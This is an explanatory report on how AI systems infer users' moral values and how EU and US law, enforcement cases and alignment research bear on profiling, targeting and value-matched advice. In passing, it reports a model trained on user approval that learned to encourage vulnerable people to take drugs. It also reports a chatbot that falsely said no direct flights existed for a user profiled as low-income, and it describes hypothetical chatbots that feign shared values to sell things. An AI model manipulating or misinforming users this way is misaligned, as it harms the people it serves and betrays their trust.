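The Court of Justice hasn't specified how strong the link between data and a sensitive trait must be for the data to count as special category data. A company that labels people "probably devout" is almost certainly handling such data, even if its labels are inaccurate. A company that stores a score for how much someone values security and uses it to recommend fixed-rate mortgages probably isn't. Full profiles of 19 values fall somewhere between, and the courts would probably be stricter if the seller advertised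 them as a way to find religious or conservative voters.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law gives people too little control over what others infer about them. Data protection law mostly regulates the collection of data and gives people only weak rights to see, correct or challenge conclusions drawn from it.

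"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before using them. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy, damages a reputation, or is hard to verify but used in important decisions. The company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

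The fertility clinic would probably fail all three parts. Applicants don't expect an employer to see their browsing, a purity score is weak evidence of how well someone would do the job, and software that is right 60% of the time isn't reliable. Under current law, applicants who suspect a problem mostly have to make that case themselves.

This proposal would protect people better against bad decisions than against manipulation. A company could have an accurate, well-documented estimate of the flat-hunter's fears and still use it to frighten her, although a strict regulator might find that purpose unacceptable.

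### Consent, objection and automated decisions

If a value profile reveals a belief, a company will usually need explicit consent to create it. If it doesn't, the company may be able to rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's rights. Consent must be freely given, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. It must also be specific, so a user who agrees to personalised answers hasn't agreed to let an insurer buy her scores. The GDPR also limits reuse of data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

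Article 21 lets people object to profiling. If they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must always stop. A company that relies on legitimate interests to profile them for other purposes can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh their interests.

Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Companies may automate such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. The rules are stricter for decisions based on special category data.

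In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency argued before the EU Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A firm that sells moral scores to employers could therefore be responsible for the rejections that follow.

A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* covers *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but the firm could explain how different data would have changed the result. If a firm claims its method is a trade secret, it must give the information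 to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

These rulings would help an applicant to the clinic who suspects a score played a part, but not if a manager seriously considered the score along with her CV and interview, because a human would then have made the decision. Most advertising also falls outside Article 22, since seeing one ad instead of another rarely has a significant effect.

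In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions but kept stricter limits on decisions based on special category data, so it matters even more there whether a moral score reveals a belief.

### Targeted advertising

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act is simpler. It bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even if they consent. If the flat-hunter's profile reveals her religion, a social network can't use it to choose her ads, but the ban doesn't apply if the profile reveals only that she likes to feel safe.

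The ban covers online platforms, meaning services that store and publish users' content, such as social networks and online marketplaces, but it exempts most small firms. A chatbot that answers one person in private may not count as an online platform, so the ban may not cover ads in its answers, although the GDPR still would.

Regulation 2024/900 has set separate rules for political advertising since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if the organisation responsible for the data collected it from the person herself, she agreed explicitly and separately to its use for political advertising, and the targeting does not involve profiling with special category data. The regulation also bans targeting people more than a year below voting age.

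These targeting rules cover only online ads, so they don't apply to the letter sent by the charity that bought the flat-hunter's value profile. If the charity had advertised its battery subsidy campaign online, it would have failed the first condition. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, which might or might not treat the profile as special category data. The advertising regulation also doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that favours one side in its ordinary answers without working for any campaign.

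Google and Meta complained that the rules were unworkable and stopped running political ads in the EU. Their withdrawal probably limited microtargeting more than the rules' conditions did.

National courts have also limited political profiling. In 2018 Spain allowed parties to collect data on people's political opinions from websites and other public sources to use in election campaigns. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the provision down in 2019 because parliament had neither specified the public interest that justified it nor provided adequate safeguards.

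### Bans on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Four things must be true for the ban to apply:

- The system uses such a technique.
- The technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
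- She makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The battery company's chatbot that pretends to share the flat-hunter's values probably meets the first condition. If it persuades her to borrow more than she can repay, it may meet all four. If she buys a slightly worse battery, the harm is too small. Political persuasion is harder to classify, because a changed vote isn't obviously a significant harm to the voter, and the average effects in experiments are small. But the Act recognises that harms can accumulate, which could matter for a chatbot that people use every day.

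The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone. The ban could therefore apply to a model like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which was trained on simulated users' approval and learned to encourage vulnerable people to take drugs.

Article 5(1)(b), which has a similar harm threshold, bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A system that exploits someone's debts could break this rule, while one that exploits an unusual fear of burglars might not.

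Article 5(1)(g) forbids systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as her face, voice or gait, and don't include the meaning of what she types. The rule therefore stops a company from inferring her politics from a photograph, but not from her questions about pensions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines draw the same distinction for emotion recognition, where the ban covers analysing someone's typing rhythm but not the content of a text.

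This distinction is hard to justify by accuracy or harm. Even non-political posts can reveal their author's party, and people disclose more to chatbots than in a photograph. A better justification is that people can choose what to write but can't easily change their faces. That choice protects them less if they don't know what can be inferred from their words.

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) may be more useful against employers. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or inferred personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A clinic that rejects job applicants because of moral scores based on months of their browsing fits this description fairly well, though the courts have not yet settled how far the ban extends.

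The Act also classifies AI for recruitment and AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Such systems will need risk management, documentation and human oversight. A 2026 amendment has delayed these requirements to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

That amendment was half of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The other half, which would change data protection law, was still a proposal in late November 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

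An early draft of the EU's Omnibus Package, leaked in November 2025, would have limited special category data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. This would have excluded inferred value scores, to companies' benefit. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the draft would have protected the statement "I am Muslim" but not a pattern of visits to political websites. In Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025), the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier objected that large technology companies no longer need to collect sensitive data because they can infer it.

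According to Brandstätter's *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (2025), the European Commission dropped this change from its official proposal of 19 November 2025. But it did propose a narrower definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. A firm that received value profiles labelled with code numbers instead of names might then have escaped the GDPR altogether. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS, strongly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

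The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Pseudonymisation offers limited protection against value profiling. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* notes that removing names and other identifiers from text doesn't prevent a model from inferring what the author is like.

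The Council's position would still make it easier to use personal data for AI. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) explains that companies could train AI on such data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, though people could object. The campaign group noyb reads the text much more broadly, arguing in *AI* that almost any processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful, including the use of old chats and social media posts. If noyb is right, a company might claim that profiling users is part of running its chatbot.

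Supporters of reform blame the present law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and deliberately left questions about AI unresolved. A company that wants to build a fairly harmless personal assistant does face uncertainty about what it is allowed to infer about users.

The proposal would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets or models by accident. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, specified that this exception should not cover sensitive data from users' prompts. It also excluded cases where a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, so the exception would not have covered deliberate profiling of beliefs. The October text has replaced that draft, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to agree its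 own position until February 2027. The Council and Parliament can negotiate the final law only after that.

### The United States

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions, attitudes and other characteristics. A profile of someone's moral values closely fits this description. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see such inferences even if a business made them internally from public information, though the business doesn't have to disclose the formula it used to make them.

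California also gives people a right to limit how businesses use their sensitive information, which includes data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs but not political opinions as such. This right applies only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics about a person. From January 2027, new rules will require many businesses that automate important decisions, such as hiring, to notify people and often to let them opt out.

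About twenty states have general privacy laws. Most count religious beliefs as sensitive and require consent to process data that reveal them, but few mention philosophical beliefs or politics. Colorado's rules specifically cover inferences that indicate someone's religious beliefs. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data altogether. Most of these laws also let people opt out of targeted advertising. But many exempt non-profit organisations, and California's law covers only businesses, so a political campaign can often use a value profile without being subject to any of these rules.

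Congress has considered general privacy bills, including the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, but hasn't passed one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Federal employment law bans religious discrimination, including some practices that look neutral but exclude a religious group without a business need. It doesn't generally stop private employers from rejecting people for their politics, although some state laws do.

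Any stronger law would have to survive the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The most relevant case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies were buying records of which medicines individual doctors prescribed and using them to tailor sales pitches. Vermont banned this unless the doctor agreed, partly because it thought the pitches worked too well. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. It held that the persuasiveness of speech doesn't justify a state in restricting it, and that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records.

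The marketing at issue in *Sorrell* closely resembles persuasion by value profile, so a ban on messages matched to people's values is unlikely to survive a court challenge in the United States. Political messages have even stronger protection than commercial ones. But *Sorrell* leaves room for privacy laws. The Court indicated that a law restricting disclosure of the records to everyone, with a few well-justified exceptions, would have been a different case. States can also punish misleading commercial claims. A law that limits who may create or sell value profiles, for any purpose, is therefore more likely to survive than one that bans using them to persuade.

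### Freedom of thought

International human rights law protects freedom of thought more strongly than privacy or free speech. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict how people express a religion or belief, but not what they think. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, said in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

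In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right to freedom of thought has four parts. People should be free to keep their thoughts to themselves, they should not be punished for their thoughts or subjected to impermissible attempts to alter them, and states should provide conditions in which people can think freely. Value profiling could threaten each of these. An inferred profile discloses what someone has chosen not to say, an employer may penalise her for it, and a manipulative chatbot may use it to change her mind.

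The right to keep one's thoughts private is hard to apply here because it is absolute. People constantly infer what others think, and a rule against this would forbid a friend from guessing that someone looking for a flat is worried. The right could be limited to inferences that reach a person's thoughts without her cooperation, but that might not cover a model that reads her messages, since it relies only on her words, as any other reader does. It is also unclear whether a wrong guess counts as revealing a thought, even though a person can be punished for a thought wrongly attributed to her.

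The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against states that make people disclose their beliefs. In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), it found that a box for religion on identity cards violated freedom of religion, partly because leaving the box blank would also draw attention to the holder. A government that inferred visa applicants' beliefs from their social media posts would raise a similar problem. Human rights treaties are harder to use against companies because the treaties bind states, though states may have a duty to regulate companies.

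No court appears to have ruled that estimating someone's values from her writing violates freedom of thought. The argument that it does is strongest when a government punishes people for inferred beliefs, and weakest when an assistant guesses a user's priorities to answer her question.

### Rules for four uses

The table applies these rules to an inferred profile:

| Use | European Union | United States |
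|---|---|---|
| Advice | Conditional: needs a legal ground, and usually explicit consent if the profile reveals a belief | Mostly open, with rights to see inferences in California |
| Commercial ad | Banned on online platforms if the profile reveals a belief; otherwise conditional, with a right to object | Mostly open, with opt-outs or consent rules in some states |
| Political ad | Online: banned if the profile reveals a belief, otherwise conditional on separate explicit consent and data from the person herself. By post: conditional under the GDPR | Open in most cases |
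| Hiring | Banned if it discriminates by religion or belief or counts as social scoring; otherwise conditional, with limits on automated rejection | Banned if it discriminates by religion; otherwise mostly open |

The EU's AI Act also bans using a profile to manipulate someone if the manipulation meets the Act's harm threshold. The ban covers advice as well as advertising.

### Enforcement so far

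The longest-running case is against Österreichische Post. In February 2019 the Austrian regulator decided that the company had broken the GDPR by estimating people's party preferences without their explicit consent, and in October it fined the company €18 million, according to the EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority* (2019). The fine also covered the company's use of data on how often people received parcels and moved house. A court cancelled the fine in 2020, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post*. After further litigation, Austria's Administrative Court upheld a reduced fine and confirmed that the estimates were special category data, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*.

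In 2023 the European Commission ran ads on X in the Netherlands to build support for a law against online child abuse material. It chose its audience partly by excluding people interested in certain politicians, parties and Christian topics. The EU's data protection supervisor ruled in 2024 that this targeting was unlawful, but issued only a reprimand because the campaign had ended. The same year, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups. Campaigners had complained that membership of a group can reveal sensitive traits, and the Commission had asked LinkedIn for information under the Digital Services Act.

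In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Gravy Analytics, a company that sold location data, of unfairly selling information about people's religious views, political activities and health that it had inferred from where they went. The FTC's order barred the company from selling or using sensitive location data except in limited circumstances.

All of these cases involved politics, religion or other traits that the law names directly, rather than scores for moral values. Individuals who sue may also get little. One Austrian was upset to learn that the postal company had linked him to a far-right party, and sought €1,000 in compensation. The Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to prove that the breach had harmed him, though the harm didn't need to be serious.

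## What an assistant gains from knowing a user's values, and how misuse could be limited

An AI assistant that knows a user's values can give advice that fits that user's priorities instead of an average person's. In the main experiment on this, value profiles changed what AI systems recommended, but the experiment didn't test whether users ended up better off. People had declared the values in those profiles themselves, so an assistant may be able to provide much of the benefit without inferring anyone's values.

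### Why one standard of advice fails

Suppose the flat-hunter's neighbour, who has similar savings and skills, also asks a chatbot whether to go freelance. Unlike her, he values independence far more than security, so a sensible friend might tell her to keep her job and him to leave his. A chatbot that recommends the same thing to everyone will give one of them bad advice, and one that only lists pros and cons leaves them the hardest part, which is weighing them.

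Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. The ratings also come from few people, a problem that Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call the "tyranny of the crowdworker" in *Personalisation within bounds*. For example, five contractors supplied half of the data for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system. When asked what a wedding looks like, WebGPT drew mainly on Western and American customs.

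A single standard therefore suits some users better than others. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested three open models in *Model vs. User* and found that all favoured self-direction over security when not told to favour either. By default, such models would probably give better advice to the neighbour than to the flat-hunter.

### Pluralistic and personalised alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of it:

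- Overton pluralism: the system presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if some evidence supports it or a large share of people would agree with it.
- Steerable pluralism: the system answers from a chosen perspective, such as a particular value, culture or school of thought.
- Distributional pluralism: the system gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 70% of Britons would advise against going freelance, so would 70% of its answers.

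Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating opinion surveys, but it would give someone who wanted advice a random draw from public opinion. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that personalised alignment is a kind of steerable pluralism in which the perspective is the individual user's.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe the difference mathematically. An ordinary language model estimates the probability of each next word from the words before it. A personalised one also takes the user into account:

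p(next word | earlier words, user)

One argument for personalising an assistant to a user's values is that it could make answers more useful, respect a wider range of ethical and cultural outlooks, and give users more control over a technology that a few developers now shape for everyone. On this view, the benefit would be greatest for people whose values are far from the average, just as a tailored suit helps most when a person is far from the average build.

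Overton pluralism helps protect privacy, because a system can set out all the reasonable answers without knowing anything about the user. Sorensen and colleagues list advice among its main applications, since seeing several views encourages people to think before they decide. Such systems are also becoming easier to build. An earlier one combined several models, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to do the same.

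The disadvantages are that the answers are long, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a weak view can look as well supported as a strong one. The flat-hunter would get good cases for staying and for leaving, but not the help that personalised advice can give in weighing them by what matters to her.

Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of limits on personalisation. Laws would rule out the worst cases, such as adapting a model to incite genocide. Each company would then set its own limits, for instance on extreme political views, and users could choose freely within both sets of limits. These layers mainly restrict what a personalised model may produce and do less to restrict what a company may do with the profile behind it.

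### Choosing the values that matter to a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the most direct test of advice matched to people's values. From their 959 completed questionnaires, they selected 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values, that differed from each other as much as possible.

Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, a festival organiser must decide whether to let a sports brand stage a night-time show in a bay where people are restoring seagrass. Other models checked that both sides of each dilemma were defensible.

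Most questions involve only a few of a person's values, so the system has to choose which ones to use. A language model first rates how relevant each value is to the question. A central value gets 1, a partly relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant one 0. The system then calculates

priority = centred score × relevance

and the two values with the highest results guide the answer. The system also tells the model to give less weight to as many as two relevant values that the user ranks below her own average.

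Suppose the system rates security and self-direction as central to the flat-hunter's question about going freelance, and benevolence as partly relevant:

| Value | Her centred score | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Self-direction | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Benevolence | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The assistant bases its answer on security and benevolence and gives less weight to self-direction, although independence is one of the main reasons people go freelance. It might advise her to keep her job for now, build up savings, and consider how a drop in income would affect anyone who depends on her.

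A moderate error in the profile could change this advice. If an AI system had inferred her values and scored self-direction at +0.3 instead of −0.4, self-direction would have a priority of 0.3, slightly ahead of benevolence. The assistant would then treat independence as one of her two main concerns. This error is plausible because the model Yun and colleagues used to infer people's values tended to overestimate self-direction.

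### How much the advice changed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept 132 dilemmas for the final test. They had several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, give advice on every dilemma to a user with each of the 152 profiles. Each version that used personal information produced 20,064 answers.

One version received the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and another received all 19 value scores. The rest used only the values the selection rule picked. For some of these, the researchers only put those values in the model's instructions. For others, they also adjusted the model itself, either by adding numbers to its internal activity while it wrote ("activation steering") or by training small add-ons that made it prefer answers expressing a given value.

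Another AI model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own ranking of the values relevant to the dilemma, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A further model scored the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Information or method | Rank correlation with user's values | Logic (1–5) |
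|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the instructions | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values plus trained add-ons | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts made almost no difference. Selected values worked better than the full profile, so a system can give better-matched advice while using less information about the user. The same was true of two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

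The strongest methods lowered the logic scores, although the AI judge may have exaggerated the drop. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, they gave 4.10 to those without personal information and 3.88 to those from the version with trained add-ons.

The advice was hardest to match to people who cared most about self-enhancement, which covers achievement, wealth and power. With the best method, the correlation was 0.41 for people who put power over others first, compared with 0.61 for those who put protecting nature first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' cautious, prosocial tendencies make matching harder. The correlation was also only 0.42 for people who put personal security first, so the flat-hunter might benefit less than many others.

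To find out how often real users face such conflicts, Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. An AI model classified 92 of them as requests for personal advice, and 23 of those, or 25% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 35%), contained a conflict between values. Those 23 messages were only 0.23% of the sample, but the count excludes conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or in requests for other kinds of help.

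### The same output in a seller's hands

The selection rule determines what to emphasise but doesn't specify whose interests the answer should serve, so an insurance company could run the same procedure when the flat-hunter visits its website and asks about going freelance. It would also find that the answer should stress security, mention the people she cares about and say little about independence. Her assistant would use this result to decide which risks to discuss with her, but the company could use it to open with a story about a freelancer who fell ill and couldn't support her mother, and leave out the policy's exclusions.

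Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice that fits someone's values is likely to be more persuasive to that person, and they call this potential "inseparable from the personalization capability itself". But they didn't measure persuasion, and earlier experiments found that tailoring AI messages usually added little to their persuasiveness.

Because no change to the method would remove the risk, they look to safeguards in how companies use it, such as telling users when an answer is tailored to their values. They instructed the model not to name those values in its answers. That is reasonable in an experiment, where the labels could influence the people rating the answers, but it would hide the tailoring in a product. An assistant could instead tell the flat-hunter that it has focused on security because she said it mattered most, and ask whether that is still true.

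### Whether users are better off

In their experiment, Poole and Jahanbakhsh told one model which values to express and had another model check whether it had, so the scores largely measured how well the first model followed instructions. They don't show that anyone made a better decision, because the people behind the 152 profiles never saw the first model's advice.

Human ratings showed a much smaller change than the correlations might suggest. Fifty-one people rated answers from 1 to 6 for how strongly they expressed particular values. Putting the selected values in the model's instructions raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62, a difference of 0.19 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The stronger methods might have produced a larger change, but the researchers didn't test them with human raters.

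Poole and Jahanbakhsh had good reason not to rely on users' opinions, because people may prefer an answer for its style or because it agrees with them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should state whose judgments define success. For personal advice, the best judge is probably the user after she has lived with the decision. Researchers could randomly give people facing real choices either advice matched to their values or ordinary advice, then ask them a year later what they did and whether they regret it.

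Advice matched to users' values could also flatter them or narrow their outlook. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce users' existing opinions, and don't assume users would endorse the results on reflection. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds the risk that people end up in separate echo chambers. If an assistant always puts the flat-hunter's security first, it may never suggest that caution has made her miss opportunities she would have enjoyed.

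An assistant can respect a user's priorities without agreeing with everything she thinks. If she believes that break-ins have gone up when they have gone down, an assistant that takes her safety seriously should correct her. It can also recommend the safer option and then give the best argument for the other one, which would combine personalised advice with some Overton pluralism.

Advice matched to a user's values may not stay matched throughout a conversation either. Liscio and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations between AI assistants and simulated users, and tracked which of two competing values the assistants expressed. When the simulated user and the assistant's instructions supported opposite values, the value the model favoured by default prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. The instructions often lost their effect even when the user supported the same value.

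Adjusting the models' internal activity kept them closer to the intended direction, but steering towards security often made the two smaller models repeat themselves endlessly. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones. Still, these models favoured self-direction over security by default, so advice that at first fits the flat-hunter's caution could drift away from it.

### Asking instead of inferring

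The evidence that profiles improve the fit of advice does not depend on inferring users' values. Inferred profiles would probably work less well because they are less accurate. An assistant may not need a stored profile at all. Liscio and colleagues found that assistants tended to follow the values a user expressed in conversation, and that also instructing them to favour those values made little difference in two of the three models.

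If the flat-hunter asks about going freelance, the assistant could ask whether she would mind an irregular income more than she would enjoy choosing her own work. Her answer would cover both values central to the question, and the assistant could discard it afterwards.

Asking users about their values also avoids some crude guesses. Kirk and colleagues describe a system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and a parent's remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of power and conformity. They point to Google DeepMind's rule that its research chatbot Sparrow should not make assumptions about the user.

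Inferring users' values can help because people don't always know them or describe them well, and some of Yun and colleagues' participants preferred the AI model's version. Answering questions also takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues point out that people poorly served by the defaults would have to make the most effort. A reasonable compromise is to let an assistant suggest a value and use it only if the user agrees. This would stop secret profiling by the assistant, but the company could still analyse the conversations later, and a deceptive chatbot could ask the same questions to sell something.

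### Letting users see and correct the profile

A user who can read her profile can correct mistakes and delete what she no longer wants a company to keep. But a model can also infer things about her during a conversation without recording them.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display that shows such impressions as they form. They trained simple classifiers called probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. On conversations held back from training, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The dashboard showed the model's current estimate of each characteristic with a confidence level, and users could change the estimates.

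Changing the chatbot's picture of the user also changed its answers, sometimes in ways a user would struggle to notice. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A user might believe this claim unless they could see the setting and connect it to the answer.

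Nineteen people tried the dashboard and generally liked seeing what the model had assumed about them. This helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. Most were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before. Language models had written the conversations used to train and test the probes, so the accuracy figures may not apply to real users.

The dashboard also didn't cover moral values, which are harder to detect than gender or age. Liscio and colleagues have built probes for ten Schwartz values, but these track the values expressed in a conversation and can't separate the user's values from the assistant's.

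Letting users see, correct or delete their profiles gives them only limited protection. A company can show users one profile and keep another, and if it still has their conversations, it can rebuild a deleted profile in minutes. Corrections also make a profile more accurate, and so more useful to anyone trying to sell the user something. Rights to correct or delete a profile work best alongside a rule against using it for anything other than assisting the user.

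### Sharing less of the profile

An assistant can answer most questions with a small part of a profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule gives the model two values to follow and up to two to play down, and the advice fitted better than when the model received all 19. Sharing less therefore improves the advice as well as privacy, which is rare among privacy measures.

The protection depends on where the selection happens. If the chatbot company selects the values itself, it still has the full profile. If an app on the user's phone selects them, the company receives only the values needed for each question, though it could still assemble the full profile over time. With four values per question, five well-chosen questions would be enough to cover all 19, but ordinary questions would take longer because the same values would keep coming up.

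Keeping the profile on the user's device also makes it harder for a company to sell the profile or lose it in a data breach. But the user would have to back it up and move it to each new device, and anyone who got into the device, including an abusive partner, could read it. The company would still receive the user's messages and could infer another profile from them.

Running the whole assistant on the device would close that gap. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's main results came from a model small enough to run on a good laptop, so advice matched to a user's values doesn't require a data centre. But the best models are far larger, and a user might reasonably prefer better reasoning about her pension to stronger protection for her values.

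### Rewriting questions before sending them

Users can also reveal less by phrasing questions impersonally. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that predicts what ChatGPT might save to its memory from a message and suggests a safer wording. For example, it is meant to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. The researchers tried two methods of teaching open models to do this, further training and including examples in the instructions.

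They reported that 94.4% of the questions rewritten by the trained models prevented attribution to the user, as did 100% of those rewritten by the models that received examples. But this test used only about 36 questions, and GPT-4o judged which version of each question was more private. A rewritten question could therefore pass by revealing less than the original, even if it still revealed a lot. Two of the researchers also checked the rewrites and mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

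The answers stayed useful for 87% of the questions rewritten by the trained models and 91% of those rewritten from examples. This loss of usefulness seems small for requests about facts or general strategies, but it could be much larger for personal advice, because the details that reveal the flat-hunter's values are often the ones that make an answer relevant to her. For example, "I'd lie awake if I didn't know what I'd earn next month. Should I go freelance?" might become "What are the pros and cons of freelancing?", and she would get the generic answer that personalised alignment is supposed to replace.

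Rewriting also doesn't hide the topics a user asks about. If all her questions come from one account, a company can still see that she keeps asking about door locks, fixed-rate mortgages and sick pay. The tool works best for someone who needs information about a sensitive subject but not an answer tailored to her. It should run on a device or service she trusts, because whoever does the rewriting sees the original question.

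### Keeping advice separate from advertising

The most direct way to keep the insurance company's pitch out of an assistant is to forbid the assistant's owner from choosing or writing ads based on what the assistant learns while giving advice. A weaker rule would allow ads based on the current question but not on the user's history. The flat-hunter might then see an ad for alarms when she asks about locks, but not one designed around months of her worries.

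Companies would lose some revenue and might start charging for assistants that are now free. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* raises the concern that personalisation will mainly benefit people who are good with technology, and higher prices would exclude more people. Separation also doesn't remove every conflict of interest. A company with no ads may still want its chatbot to keep people talking or persuade them to renew their subscriptions, and training on users' approval can produce manipulation even without an advertiser.

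Legislators could place a duty of loyalty to users on companies whose assistants give personal advice, similar to lawyers' duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own when they use what clients tell them. The duty would cover tricks that nobody has thought to ban, and a company couldn't avoid it by getting the user to tick a consent box.

But courts would have to decide what counts as the user's interest, which is hard when people disagree about what a good life is. Companies might avoid the risk by refusing to give personal advice. The duty also wouldn't bind a campaign that bought someone's profile, since that person never asked the campaign for advice.

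### What developers promise

When Dash and colleagues checked OpenAI's policy on ChatGPT's memory in January 2026, it allowed users to read, change and delete notes. Unless the user asks, ChatGPT is not supposed to save passing facts, overly personal details or sensitive information, but the audit found sensitive information in some notes anyway.

Even an assistant that followed the policy perfectly could still build a value profile. The policy favours lasting preferences over passing facts, and values are among the most lasting preferences people have. A note that the flat-hunter wants a predictable income would probably be allowed, and a reader could infer a good deal from it about how much she values security.

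OpenAI's and Meta's promises about advertising leave a similar gap, since neither company appears to rule out choosing ads based on a user's evident concern for safety. Companies can also change their policies, so users would be better protected if regulators could enforce the promises and outsiders could check whether companies keep them.

### Testing for manipulation from outside

Outside testers could adapt Timoneda's scripted conversations to look for manipulation without seeing the company's data. They would have pairs of simulated users who differ only in their values ask the same question, then look for differences in the answers that good advice can't explain. It is fine if the anxious user hears more about sick pay, but not if the assistant recommends an expensive policy only to her or leaves out the exclusions only for her.

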